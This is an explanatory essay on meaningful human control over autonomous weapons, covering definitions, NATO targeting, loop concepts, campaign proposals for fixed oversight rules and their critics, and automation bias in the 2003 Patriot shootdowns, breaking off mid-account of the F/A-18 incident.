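# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons: fixed oversight rules, their critics and the alternatives

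## Autonomous weapons and the human in the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, after a person activates it, can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further human intervention. The wording follows Directive 3000.09, a 2012 policy of the US Department of Defense. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013), an early legal study by two lawyers at the US Naval War College, took the directive as its starting point. Most later definitions stay close to it and depend on what the weapon does, so a weapon can qualify whether it uses a neural network or a pressure plate, and it need not look like a robot.

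*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), describes how these weapons use sensors and a "target profile". The sensors measure heat, shape, speed, weight or radar signals, among other things. The profile is a stored set of characteristics, such as the radar signature of one type of military vehicle. When the readings match the profile, the weapon strikes. The person who switched it on may know the profile well, but does not know which object will set off a strike, or exactly when and where. Mines work this way, as do some loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle over an area and dive on a target) and the close-in weapons that shoot down missiles approaching a warship. Armed forces mostly use such weapons against missiles, radars and ships, away from civilians and with someone watching,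 though the ICRC sees these practices becoming less strict.

Most diplomacy over autonomous weapons takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons which cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has 128 states parties. Because they decide by consensus, one objecting state can block a measure, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explained.

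A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the treaty worked from 2024 to 2026 on a draft called the rolling text. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covered weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon can still fit this description if an operator sets the parameters of the target. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* noted concerns that the word "identify" would narrow the scope. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Hours earlier, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, its chair had stated for the record that the agreed characterisation depends on what a system can do, regardless of the purpose its makers intended.

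A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its pilot, who may be a continent away, still picks the target and decides to fire. According to Cottier (2023) in *Emergence of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)*, a report for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a drone may follow a programmed route or track a target automatically and remain an ordinary armed drone, as long as a person makes those two choices. Autonomy is separate from distance, and a mine is autonomous even though it has no radio link or computer.

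Decision-support software is the other technology closely related to autonomous weapons. It turns intelligence into a recommendation, a ranking or an estimate, and a person then decides whether to attack with a separate weapon. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) describes two such programs, one that estimates how effective a weapon will be and one that estimates collateral damage. Neither can fire anything, which formally distinguishes them from autonomous weapons. The difference is smaller in practice if the person accepts whatever the program recommends, so evidence about such software is also relevant to autonomous weapons.

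### One attack, from aim to impact

An attack by a modern military involves many decisions before anyone fires. Ekelhof reconstructed NATO's procedure from its doctrine, from courses and exercises, and from conversations with more than fifty practitioners. The procedure has six phases, and the weapon is used only in the fifth. On the Red Cross blog in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), Ekelhof worked through a routine case in which an F-16 has to bomb a military compound with a GPS-guided bomb.

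The first decisions are political. The North Atlantic Council, where NATO's member states sit, decides that military intervention is necessary, sets the aims and approves broad sets of targets, such as air defences or supply depots. A joint force commander turns the aims into military tasks. Staff then develop individual targets, which can take months. They study how the parts of the enemy's system depend on one another, check the intelligence, and ask whether attacking the target would be lawful and would serve the commander's purpose. A board reviews the target, and the commander approves, rejects or suspends it. Specialists match a weapon to the target and estimate the civilian harm. The commander then gives final approval and assigns the attack to a unit. According to Ekelhof, intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of this work.

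The pilot joins the process late and receives a briefing with the coordinates, the damage estimate, the recommended weapon and the weather, here thick cloud and heavy rain. The pilot flies to where the bomb can reach the compound but cannot see it, and so relies on checks that others have made. A computer suggests when to release the bomb, the pilot presses a switch, and the bomb steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or carry out a legal analysis during the flight. (When a target turns up unexpectedly, staff compress the earlier stages, and the pilot may not know what type of target it is.) A damage assessment follows and feeds into the next round of planning.

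In a second hypothetical attack, the aim is to break the enemy's air defences, and the staff choose a different weapon, loitering munitions that search for radars. The ICRC also uses this kind of attack as an illustration. The table compares the two attacks.

| Step | Guided bomb against one compound | Loitering munitions against radars |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Commander derives tasks from political guidance | Same |
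| Target choice | Commander approves this compound | Commander approves a type of object |
| Weapon choice | Specialists choose the bomb and estimate harm around the compound | Specialists choose the munition; someone also sets the profile, the area and the search time |
| Launch | Pilot presses the release switch | Operator launches the munitions |
| Search | None: the staff supplied the coordinates | Sensors scan the area; a person can follow this only through a data link |
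| Selection | Commander made it before take-off | Readings match the profile; a person may have to approve, may be able to stop the strike, or may have no part in it |
| Impact | Bomb hits the coordinates | Munition dives on whatever matched |

People decide a good deal in both columns, but the particular target is chosen at different times. In the bombing, people choose it early, with a file of intelligence and time for argument. In the radar attack, it is chosen after launch, in a place the operator may not be able to see, and whether any person takes part in the choice depends on how the engineers built the weapon and how the commander chose to use it.

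### In, on and out of the loop

Three labels describe the possibilities at that late stage. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. The standard example is the fire-and-forget missile. A pilot identifies a target, and the missile locks on to it, then flies and strikes without help. A human is still in the loop because the label concerns target selection, and a person selected the target before launch. One approval can also cover several objects. In the September 2026 talks, the United Nations chair distinguished a particular formation that the attackers have selected themselves, which is a human choice, from a class of objects within which the system selects the targets.

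With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The American Patriot air-defence battery can operate like this. In the sequence above, the person stands between selection and impact. At least 30 countries have defensive systems of this sort, by Cottier's figure, because an incoming missile leaves too little time for anyone to approve each shot. It also leaves little time for the kind of staff work that took months before the F-16's flight, which is why Ekelhof left self-defence systems out of the analysis. People then exercise control mainly through the settings they choose beforehand and their power to stop the weapon.

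When the human is out of the loop, nobody approves an engagement or can stop it. The clearest existing example is an anti-vehicle mine that its user cannot switch off remotely. The last human decision is where and when to lay it. Sources differ, however, on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Schmitt and Thurnher reported in 2013 that the United States was fielding no fully autonomous weapons, whereas the ICRC counts mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

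The labels describe how a weapon is used more than the weapon itself. Israel's Iron Dome, for example, can run automatically or with an operator intervening. A weapon with a human on the loop or out of it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon, but one that needs a person's approval for each target does not, and American policy calls it semi-autonomous. A law requiring such approval every time would therefore effectively ban the use of any weapon in its autonomous mode, including Patriot batteries.

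### Three rules addressed to people

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others. Most of the argument about human control concerns three of its rules.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the former. The status of a person or object can change quickly. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to carry troops is a lawful target only while it is used that way, and a soldier who surrenders or lies wounded is no longer a lawful target.

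Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both sides of the comparison depend on the time and place of the strike. The same radar may matter a great deal on the first night of an air campaign and hardly at all a week later.

The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that reduce civilian harm, warn civilians where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack if it turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC infers that an attacker considering a very fast weapon may have to use another one instead, if doing so is feasible and would leave time to intervene and so reduce harm to civilians.

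All three rules address human beings, partly because IHL binds states, parties to a conflict and individuals, in the wording of the GGE on LAWS draft, and does not bind machines. The treaty text on precautions refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Another reason is the kind of judgement the rules require. A soldier who lowers a rifle to surrender and one who is about to shoulder it may produce similar sensor readings, but the law treats them in opposite ways. There is also no agreed formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage, so someone has to make the comparison and answer for it afterwards.

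A person who launches the radar-hunting munitions cannot judge the particular strike, because nobody yet knows what the weapon will hit. The ICRC would therefore require the user to judge, at activation, every strike the weapon might make throughout the area and time in which it is active. It treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, but acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins. If an attack begins only when the sensors find a match, and the human is out of the loop, nobody is present at its start to apply the law.

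### What counts as enough

The three rules require judgement but don't specify its form, such as approving a target on a screen or keeping a finger near a stop button. A fixed-control rule demands the same human act, such as approval of each target, in every use of a weapon. Many proposals for "meaningful human control" have been attempts to find a single standard of this kind. *Filling the Empty Box*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, credits the British group Article 36 with bringing that phrase to the centre of the debate. A fixed rule is attractive because a commander can learn it in a minute and an investigator can check afterwards whether people complied with it.

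The F-16 pilot released the bomb by hand, which would satisfy a rule that a human must release every weapon, but this may not settle whether the pilot controlled the attack. Ekelhof's ICRC post gave arguments both ways: pressing a switch when a computer suggests it is hardly an informed decision, but the pilot was sending a weapon with known effects to a known target and had a briefing to rely on. Other people had judged the target earlier, in a different place.

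Governments have agreed that autonomous weapons need human control, but not on what humans must do to exercise it. The September 2026 report affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, as Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) observed. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that this does not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. A week later, during preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that states should decide the forms of control for themselves, while Austria said that humans must always remain in control. In November the conference gave the experts two more years and, as Anews reported, left open whether any eventual instrument will be binding. Binding or not, its drafters will have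 to specify which human acts, at which points between the commander's aim and the impact, are enough for human control.

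## Proposals that required a human decision in every attack

Scientists and campaigners proposed requiring specific human acts well before governments took up the subject. In September 2009 Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro, Noel Sharkey and Rob Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), a few lines long, called for talks on banning armed autonomous systems, on the grounds that machines should not decide to kill people. In October 2010 a workshop of experts in Berlin adopted a fuller text by majority vote, though some participants disagreed with the wording or with the ethics behind it.

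The Berlin Statement called it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon the application of force" in war. It required at least one human being to be personally and legally responsible for each such decision. A footnote listed the decisions as those to kill, injure or incapacitate a person, to start combat between military units, and to start a war. The list oddly includes both a rifleman's choice and a cabinet's, but omits a strike on an unmanned radar in a battle already under way. The statement also didn't specify what the responsible person must know, or how many targets one decision may cover. It was clearer about weapons, proposing to prohibit armed autonomous robots, with room for exceptions where automation had long been customary or where it protected human life from an immediate threat. It also proposed limits on the range, payload and number of remotely piloted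 weapons.

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a joint report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC), proposed a treaty banning "fully autonomous weapons". The term covered all robotic weapons with a human out of the loop, as well as those with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. The ban would not have covered a weapon that fires by itself under a supervisor who can really intervene, so it did not require a human to approve each target.

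Human Rights Watch did not settle how much time or information an operator needs for supervision to be real, and its examples show why this is hard to do. An operator of C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, had about half a second to overrule it. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator monitoring Mantis, a similar German gun, could overrule it at all. It classed both weapons as automatic rather than autonomous and recommended further study of such systems.

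Human Rights Watch (2013) kept this definition in a review of Directive 3000.09 the following April. But in the same review, which Stop Killer Robots (2013) also published, Human Rights Watch called a human "in the loop" for lethal decisions a "basic requirement" and credited the directive with recognising it. The directive contains no such requirement, and a supervisor on the loop would not satisfy one. Human Rights Watch's demand therefore shifted between human approval and human supervision.

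### Article 36 and the "individual attack"

The phrase "meaningful human control" came out of a British argument. In a 2011 doctrine note, the UK Ministry of Defence described a drone that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry wrote that letting the drone fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the control system properly assessed the legal principles. Ministers, meanwhile, were promising Parliament that weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36 compared the two positions in *Killer Robots* (2013) and asked the government to explain what the promised control consisted of. The paper came out on 23 April, the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots began its work in London, according to Article 36's *Campaigners say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*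 (2013).

The group wanted meaningful human control "over individual attacks". It named three requirements but did not present the list as complete. First, the operator and the others who plan the attack need information about the target area, the aims of the mission and the weapon's immediate and longer-term effects there, and they need to know why any specific object was identified as a target. Second, a human operator must start the attack by a positive action. Third, the people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for its outcome.

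Article 36 said expressly that setting a weapon's parameters beforehand was not enough, since it could not imagine any autonomous weapon operating without them. In June a minister offered the House of Commons roughly this safeguard as reassurance, saying that a person always sets the parameters of the automatic mode in the few British defensive systems that have one (debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament, *Lethal Autonomous Robotics*, 2013).

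The group asked for a treaty against weapons that could carry out attacks without meaningful control. It did not condemn the anti-missile guns on ships or the sensor-fuzed munitions already in service. Users of these weapons relied on knowing how the sensor worked and on limiting where and how long it ran, and the group complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how tight those limits had to be. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, has objected in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025) that the 2013 paper uses its central phrase first as a standard for conducting each attack and then, a few paragraphs later, as a test of which weapons are too autonomous to build. The objection has some merit, because a loitering munition capable of uncontrolled attacks can also be used in a tightly controlled one. The standard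 would permit that use, but the test might ban the munition.

### A treaty with an approval step

Unlike the texts discussed so far, *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, an ICRAC working paper from the same spring (Gubrud and Altmann 2013), explicitly required a person to approve each target. It called for a human decision for "each single use of violent force". For every use of a robotic weapon against any target, lethal or not, a human being would select the target and decide to engage it. The human had to be "in the loop" and "not 'on the loop.'"

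They divided the job between a commander and an operator, who could be the same person. The commander must be able to tell combatants from civilians and weigh the harm against the military objective without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessed data. If the information is too poor for that, the commander holds fire. The operator must control selection and engagement firmly enough to make unintended strikes nearly impossible, and must otherwise refuse to use the system. When several possible targets are on the screen, the operator might have to perform one unmistakable action to select a target and another to fire. The ban on machine preprocessing alone would rule out much ordinary modern targeting, in which software cleans up an image before any analyst sees it.

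Gubrud and Altmann went into so much detail so that inspectors could verify compliance. A weapon that finds and tracks targets and then waits for a "go" signal can become fully autonomous through a change in software, and they thought it virtually impossible to prove that no such option exists. They proposed checking each engagement afterwards. The console would record what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls and the commands. A sealed device of known design, called a glass box, would store a time stamp and a "hash" of the record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters even one bit of the record. The state would keep the record, and inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the codes. A second glass box on the weapon would log the moment of firing, which has to come after the command. If someone later alleged an autonomous attack, the state could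 produce the record and the inspectors could confirm that nobody had changed it.

Such a system could give good evidence that a command came from the console before the weapon fired. Its proposers say it is difficult to prove which person gave the command. A video of someone's hands also shows little of what that person understood.

The proposed treaty made an exception for defences against incoming missiles and shells. These could fire by themselves under supervision where human reactions are too slow, but they would have to wait for a human decision for as long as safety allowed and could never engage human targets on their own. The treaty might also exclude simple devices such as mines and heat-seeking missiles as merely "automatic".

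ICRAC's *Technical statement by the International Committee for Robot Arms Control* (2014), delivered to the first UN meeting of experts on autonomous weapons that May, set three minimum conditions for meaningful control. A commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area and be able to react to any changes since the attack was planned. Someone must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the nature of the target, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and the likely incidental harm. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly. These conditions do not include an approval step, although it is hard to see how anyone could deliberate on the nature of a target that a weapon has not yet found. ICRAC thought fixed defensive systems might be acceptable against munitions, in uncluttered surroundings and under constant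 watch.

### One attack or six

Much of the disagreement between these proposals, and the meaning of some of them, depends on what counts as an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence", which leaves open how much a single attack includes. *Compliance with IHL in the Development and Use of AWS* (2023), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), collects the competing views. The United States has argued that a single firing may be only one part of an attack, and that activating a weapon may not be an attack at all. Some experts at a 2022 SIPRI workshop answered that "every shot is an attack". The difference matters legally because each new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions.

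Suppose a commander launches six radar-hunting munitions at an air-defence belt with six radars. The law requires six assessments if each shot is an attack, but a single assessment may be enough if the whole strike counts as one attack.

Article 36's 2013 call for a positive human action to initiate the attack also supports two different rules, depending on when the attack begins. SIPRI put the earliest plausible start at the moment when the activated weapon begins comparing its sensor readings with the target profile, and the latest at the moment when it applies force. If the attack starts at the earlier moment, the launch is the required action, and one launch order can cover all six radars. If it starts at the later moment, a person has to act just before each impact, which amounts to approving each target.

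The ICRC holds that people are accountable for determining whether their attacks are lawful. It also insists that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even if the weapon's promoters describe the machine as making "decisions". If that is right, every autonomous weapon already satisfies a rule that only requires a human decision in every attack, so the rule forbids nothing. To restrict any weapon, it would have to specify what the human must know and judge.

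Article 36 recognized part of the difficulty in defining an attack. It accepted that one attack can include several target objects, but held that control stops being meaningful when a weapon undertakes multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target, the context and the effects. By that standard, a weapon that strikes six radars on one ridge in one evening might be acceptable, but one that searches for targets across a province for a week presumably would not. The group set no numerical limits on area or duration. In *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016), it was still asking the British government to explain what autonomous weapons meant for the concept of an "individual attack".

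Here is how the five proposals would apply to the six munitions, as far as their wording allows an answer.

| Proposal | One launch order, nobody supervising | One launch order, a supervisor who can stop each strike | A person approves each radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin Statement (2010) | Forbidden | Probably forbidden; "autonomous" has no definition | Allowed, within limits on range and numbers |
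| *Losing Humanity* (2012) | Forbidden | Allowed if the supervision is real | Allowed |
| Article 36 (2013) | Depends on whether this is one attack | Depends on whether this is one attack | Allowed if the person has enough information |
| Gubrud and Altmann (2013) | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if people judge without machine assessment |
| ICRAC's conditions (2014) | Forbidden | Allowed only with full awareness and time to deliberate | Allowed on the same conditions, with a way to abort |

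Only Gubrud and Altmann required a human to approve each radar. All five proposals would allow this, at least under certain conditions, which may help explain why later readers thought they all required it.

### How the phrase came to mean a button

People soon dropped the words "over individual attacks". UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014) that people were using the shorter phrase without specifying whether the control was over the weapon system, its critical functions (selecting and attacking targets) or each attack. Some people took control to mean that an operator monitors the system and makes every critical decision. Others thought that careful design and reliable performance could be enough, with nobody in the loop for each attack.

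In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof described three imaginary states that interpret the term differently. State X requires informed human approval of each action a weapon takes, State Y is satisfied if an operator can oversee and veto, and State Z regards the original programming as enough control. All three can vote for meaningful human control. By Crootof's account, campaigners for a ban favoured State X's reading because it leaves only semi-autonomous weapons lawful. Thomas Nash of Article 36 had told the 2014 meeting that the concept can require "deliberative moral reasoning, by human beings, over individual attacks". *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, called for control over individual attacks and not just over operations, and its description of a commander who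 "would choose when weapons fire on targets" comes close to requiring approval of each strike.

Heather Roff, who began developing the concept of meaningful human control with Richard Moyes of Article 36 in 2014, thinks it is a mistake to read it as requiring a human decision in every attack. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, written after a conference in Vienna, Roff argued that the concept has always meant processes and rules that humans create and run, not physical control of the weapon or a button push for every engagement. No one has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon after its release, from slings to nuclear missiles. Roff also thinks that requiring a button push leads to bad results, since it can favour an unguided mortar over a more accurate system simply because a person fired the mortar. By Roff's account, Moyes focused on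 the level of the attack as a way to confine a weapon in time and space, for instance with a geographical fence. Moyes also said privately that the phrase was a "political concept" meant to bring states to the negotiating table.

The 2013 text supports Roff on the narrow point. It allows several targets in one attack and does not require an operator to press a button for each shot, and Article 36 (2015) told British members of Parliament that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer tells them to. The text fits the broader claim less well, because Article 36 did ask for a positive action by an operator and for specific information about specific objects, which is more than a general framework of rules. Roff's account fits better with the joint work that followed, which by 2016 placed control before, during and after a war. It seems that the concept began with a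 human act at the start of an attack, and that Roff and Moyes widened it while much of the campaign was narrowing it.

Crootof thought the confusion over what "meaningful human control" meant could be useful, because states often agree first on a vague principle, such as a right to life, and argue later about what it covers. The law of weapons already contains two vague prohibitions, on weapons that are indiscriminate by nature and on those that cause superfluous injury. Both are clear in extreme cases but leave room for good-faith dispute about the rest. Campaigners called all anti-personnel mines indiscriminate, for example, and the United States replied that mines which disarm themselves are not. Meaningful human control has clear extremes too. A well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does is in control, while an untrained person who presses a button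 whenever a red light comes on is not, and would probably be blamed unfairly for what the weapon did. Longer lists of criteria are of limited help, because states will then argue about what counts as "sufficient information" or "proper training".

But Crootof argues that any definition of meaningful human control needs an "interpretive floor" of distinction, proportionality and precautions. A definition may add to these rules, but not if it puts soldiers and civilians in more danger for the sake of control. In Crootof's view, ICRAC's three conditions fail this test. Applied to all attacks, they would outlaw many familiar weapons, because commanders have lacked a perfect view of the target since the catapult and nobody can call back a thrown rock. They could also push a commander to send a piloted bomber where a precision-guided munition would put fewer people at risk. The catapult is a good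 example against requiring "full" awareness, but ICRAC was describing control over systems that choose targets for themselves, and a catapult crew has at least chosen what to aim at.

### The case for a fixed rule

Article 36 defended requiring a human decision in every attack with an argument from moral agency. It held that the proportionality rule requires a person to make a moral judgement, whereas British doctrine had treated proportionality as a difficult problem for a machine to solve. The group also argued that the law draws its strength from people who could break it and repeatedly choose not to, which is how customary law forms. A machine that cannot choose to disobey adds nothing to this practice, and hardly anyone would want to deploy one that can. Human Rights Watch and IHRC added that people feel the weight of killing and can be moved by the person in front of them, and that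 a machine which understands neither life nor its loss offends human dignity when it selects someone to die.

If this argument is right, a human has to judge however good the sensors become, which makes it stronger than any argument based on predicted error rates. But it does not quite show that a human must judge each target separately, or in the last seconds before a strike. A commander who studies a radar site for a month may exercise more moral agency than an operator with half a minute and a blurred image. The argument is most persuasive for attacks on people, because their status can change between the planning and the strike.

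The other main argument for requiring human control concerns responsibility. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for subordinates' crimes only if the commander had effective control over them and failed to prevent or punish the crimes. Human Rights Watch and IHRC reasoned that a commander could neither prevent nor punish what an autonomous weapon does, and so would usually escape liability. If the law required human control, the person who chose to fire would be directly liable, and using a weapon without such control could be a crime even when nothing went wrong. They concluded that holding someone responsible for a wrong depends on specific control, and drew a parallel with the International Court of Justice, which has held that a state answers for an armed group's violations only if it had effective control of the specific operation, and that general support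 for the group is not enough.

Crootof doubts that this closes the accountability gap, because international criminal law punishes wilful conduct. An operator may make an informed decision to deploy a well-tested weapon, which then does something terrible that no one intended. No one has committed a war crime in that case, even though the person in control is known. Crootof would rather make states pay for such harm under a system of "war torts". The objection applies less to a rule that requires approval of each target, because the operator has then chosen what the weapon hit. But an operator who approved a target by honest mistake would be no easier to prosecute.

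A rule requiring a human decision also has the practical merit that anyone can understand it. Gubrud, a drafter of the Berlin Statement, made this case in ICRAC's *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*. Gubrud conceded that arguments from existing law will not produce a complete ban, that people also misjudge figures seen through smoke, and that a robot that recognises armed men might well kill fewer bystanders than a 500-pound bomb dropped on the roof. Gubrud proposed a new principle, "machines shall not decide to kill", which most people accept on hearing it and which a treaty could grow around. Gubrud accepted that any such line leaves some unclear cases and that its exact position may be somewhat arbitrary, but considered it more important to draw one before machines routinely make decisions about violence.

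The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is a precedent for requiring a human decision. It prohibits anti-personnel mines that the victim sets off and permits those that a soldier detonates by command. As Human Rights Watch and IHRC pointed out, the treaty prohibits a Claymore mine with a tripwire but not the same mine when a soldier fires it by remote control. The rule depends only on who triggers the mine, so it can be applied without assessing the soldier's judgement.

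Nearly everyone who proposed requiring a human decision in every attack made an exception for missile defence. Gubrud thought the case for automatic fire against incoming weapons was so strong that any credible treaty would have to allow it, provided the system was normally switched off and strictly supervised. Drafters would then have to define what counts as a defensive system, an immediate threat and a reaction time too short for humans. The general rule would remain, but inspectors and lawyers would spend much of their time on the exception.

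### Nuclear weapons

The United States has adopted a rule requiring a human in the loop for nuclear weapons, but not for conventional ones. Under the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the country keeps a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. An essay in Providence in November 2024 described this as the only mention of a human in the loop in American defence strategy and policy, although officials often assure audiences that the rule is general. The review sets out the policy of the administration that issued it, and a later administration can replace it.

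The rule suits the decision to launch nuclear weapons for reasons that rarely hold elsewhere. Both the decision and the person who makes it are known in advance. The decision comes up so seldom that requiring a human each time takes almost no extra staff and barely slows operations, whereas a battery facing forty rockets would need forty approvals. Nobody has to settle whether six warheads make one attack or six, because the rule applies to the president's decision and not to each target. A false alarm could kill millions of people, and no one can undo a launch, so even a damaging delay may be worth accepting. Missile warning can leave a president very little time, but usually minutes, while the crew of a ship's last-ditch gun has seconds.

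The review's wording covers actions critical to "informing" the president as well as the final order, so it would not be enough for the president to confirm a warning that software alone had assessed. The review does not specify which actions are critical or how closely a person must check the software's output. It also allows a missile to fly by itself once someone has launched it. The Berlin signatories had instead wanted a ban on putting nuclear weapons on any new autonomous or remotely operated system.

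The essay in Providence otherwise objects to talk of loops because speakers seldom say which loop they mean. A pilot who launches a fire-and-forget missile, for example, is in the loop for choosing the target but not for steering the missile. The nuclear rule is much less ambiguous on this point because the review names the decision that a human must be part of.

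## What approval by a human operator achieves

A rule that a person must approve each target assumes that the person will refuse in the right cases. The best evidence on whether people do this comes from air defence. Crews have worked since the 1980s with systems that detect and classify targets, and investigators have examined several of their worst mistakes in detail.

### What the operator sees, checks and changes

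Much of what outsiders know about the American Patriot battery comes from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the battery's two modes. In both, the radar detects an object, the computer classifies it, and the crew sees the result on a screen. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode, and can also abort a missile in flight.

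An operator who sees the symbol for an incoming missile is seeing the classifier's conclusion, not the object itself. Looking at the symbol for longer gives no further reason to believe or doubt it. To check it, the operator needs a source outside the classifier, such as a list of friendly flights or a call to headquarters. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, the political scientists Bode and Watts (2021) proposed three conditions for control over a targeting decision. Operators must understand how the system reaches its decisions and where it tends to fail, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice instead of simply trusting it. An operator of the radar-hunting munitions described earlier would also need an outside source. The screen might show a match with the target profile, but only separate intelligence could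 reveal that the radar now stands beside a clinic.

Approval by a human operator changes the outcome in a fairly narrow set of cases. The machine has to be wrong about the object, or right about it without accounting for something that makes the attack unlawful. The operator has to have a way to notice the problem and has to notice it in time, and the refusal has to stop the weapon. In all other cases, careful and careless operators produce the same result.

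Refusing approval can also be a mistake. A crew that rejects a true missile warning may be dead a minute later, so "when in doubt, hold fire" is a much more dangerous rule for a Patriot crew than for an officer considering a strike on a parked truck.

### How automation bias arises

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) distinguishes errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, sometimes against contrary evidence. A rule requiring approval mainly has to guard against errors of commission, because the operator is responding to the machine's proposals. But an operator who sees only those proposals can also miss what the machine left out.

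Automation bias can develop from sensible behaviour. Suppose a system is right 199 times in 200. An operator who investigates every recommendation will confirm 199 of them. Those investigations take effort and seem to achieve nothing, so the operator gradually checks less and relies on the recommendation instead. The one wrong recommendation looks like the rest, so the operator may approve it too. This fits a 2016 review of the experimental literature by the medical-informatics researchers David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A more accurate classifier can therefore make the whole system safer while making human approval a weaker check.

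Monitoring is also hard work, and people are bad at it. A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help after the 2003 shootdowns described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators who rarely run an engagement themselves lose practice and are slow to understand what is happening when they suddenly have to step in.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita sorted the causes of excessive trust in automated systems into those that lie with the user, the technical design and the organisation. An operator may know too little about the system, a display may not show how uncertain a classification is, or an army may train its crews to believe the machine. Such training matters for any approval rule because the same organisation usually writes the rule and trains the approvers.

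People can also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, and reject good advice from a machine. Training that teaches operators only to be suspicious may replace the first error with this one.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) query and received no reply. They fired and killed both of the Tornado's airmen.

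The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarised the inquiry. The battery's computer identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria that covered the many types available worldwide. These criteria should have been tailored to the known threat from Iraq, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF query that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew reached battalion headquarters by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.

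The crew did check, but the check added less than it appeared to. Patriot treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's query returned a fact that already supported the classification. A crew without automation bias might well have fired on the same information.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British inquiry. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives a figure of less than ten seconds, possibly counting from a later moment. The inquiry thought a delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. US Central Command concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within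 the rules of engagement (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

Commanders responded by adding a human step to give people a second look. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". On 2 April, interference produced a radar track that looked like a ballistic missile. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The officer did not know, or did not remember, that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order in effect gave permission to fire, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker, switched on near the expected target, detected no ballistic missile there and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

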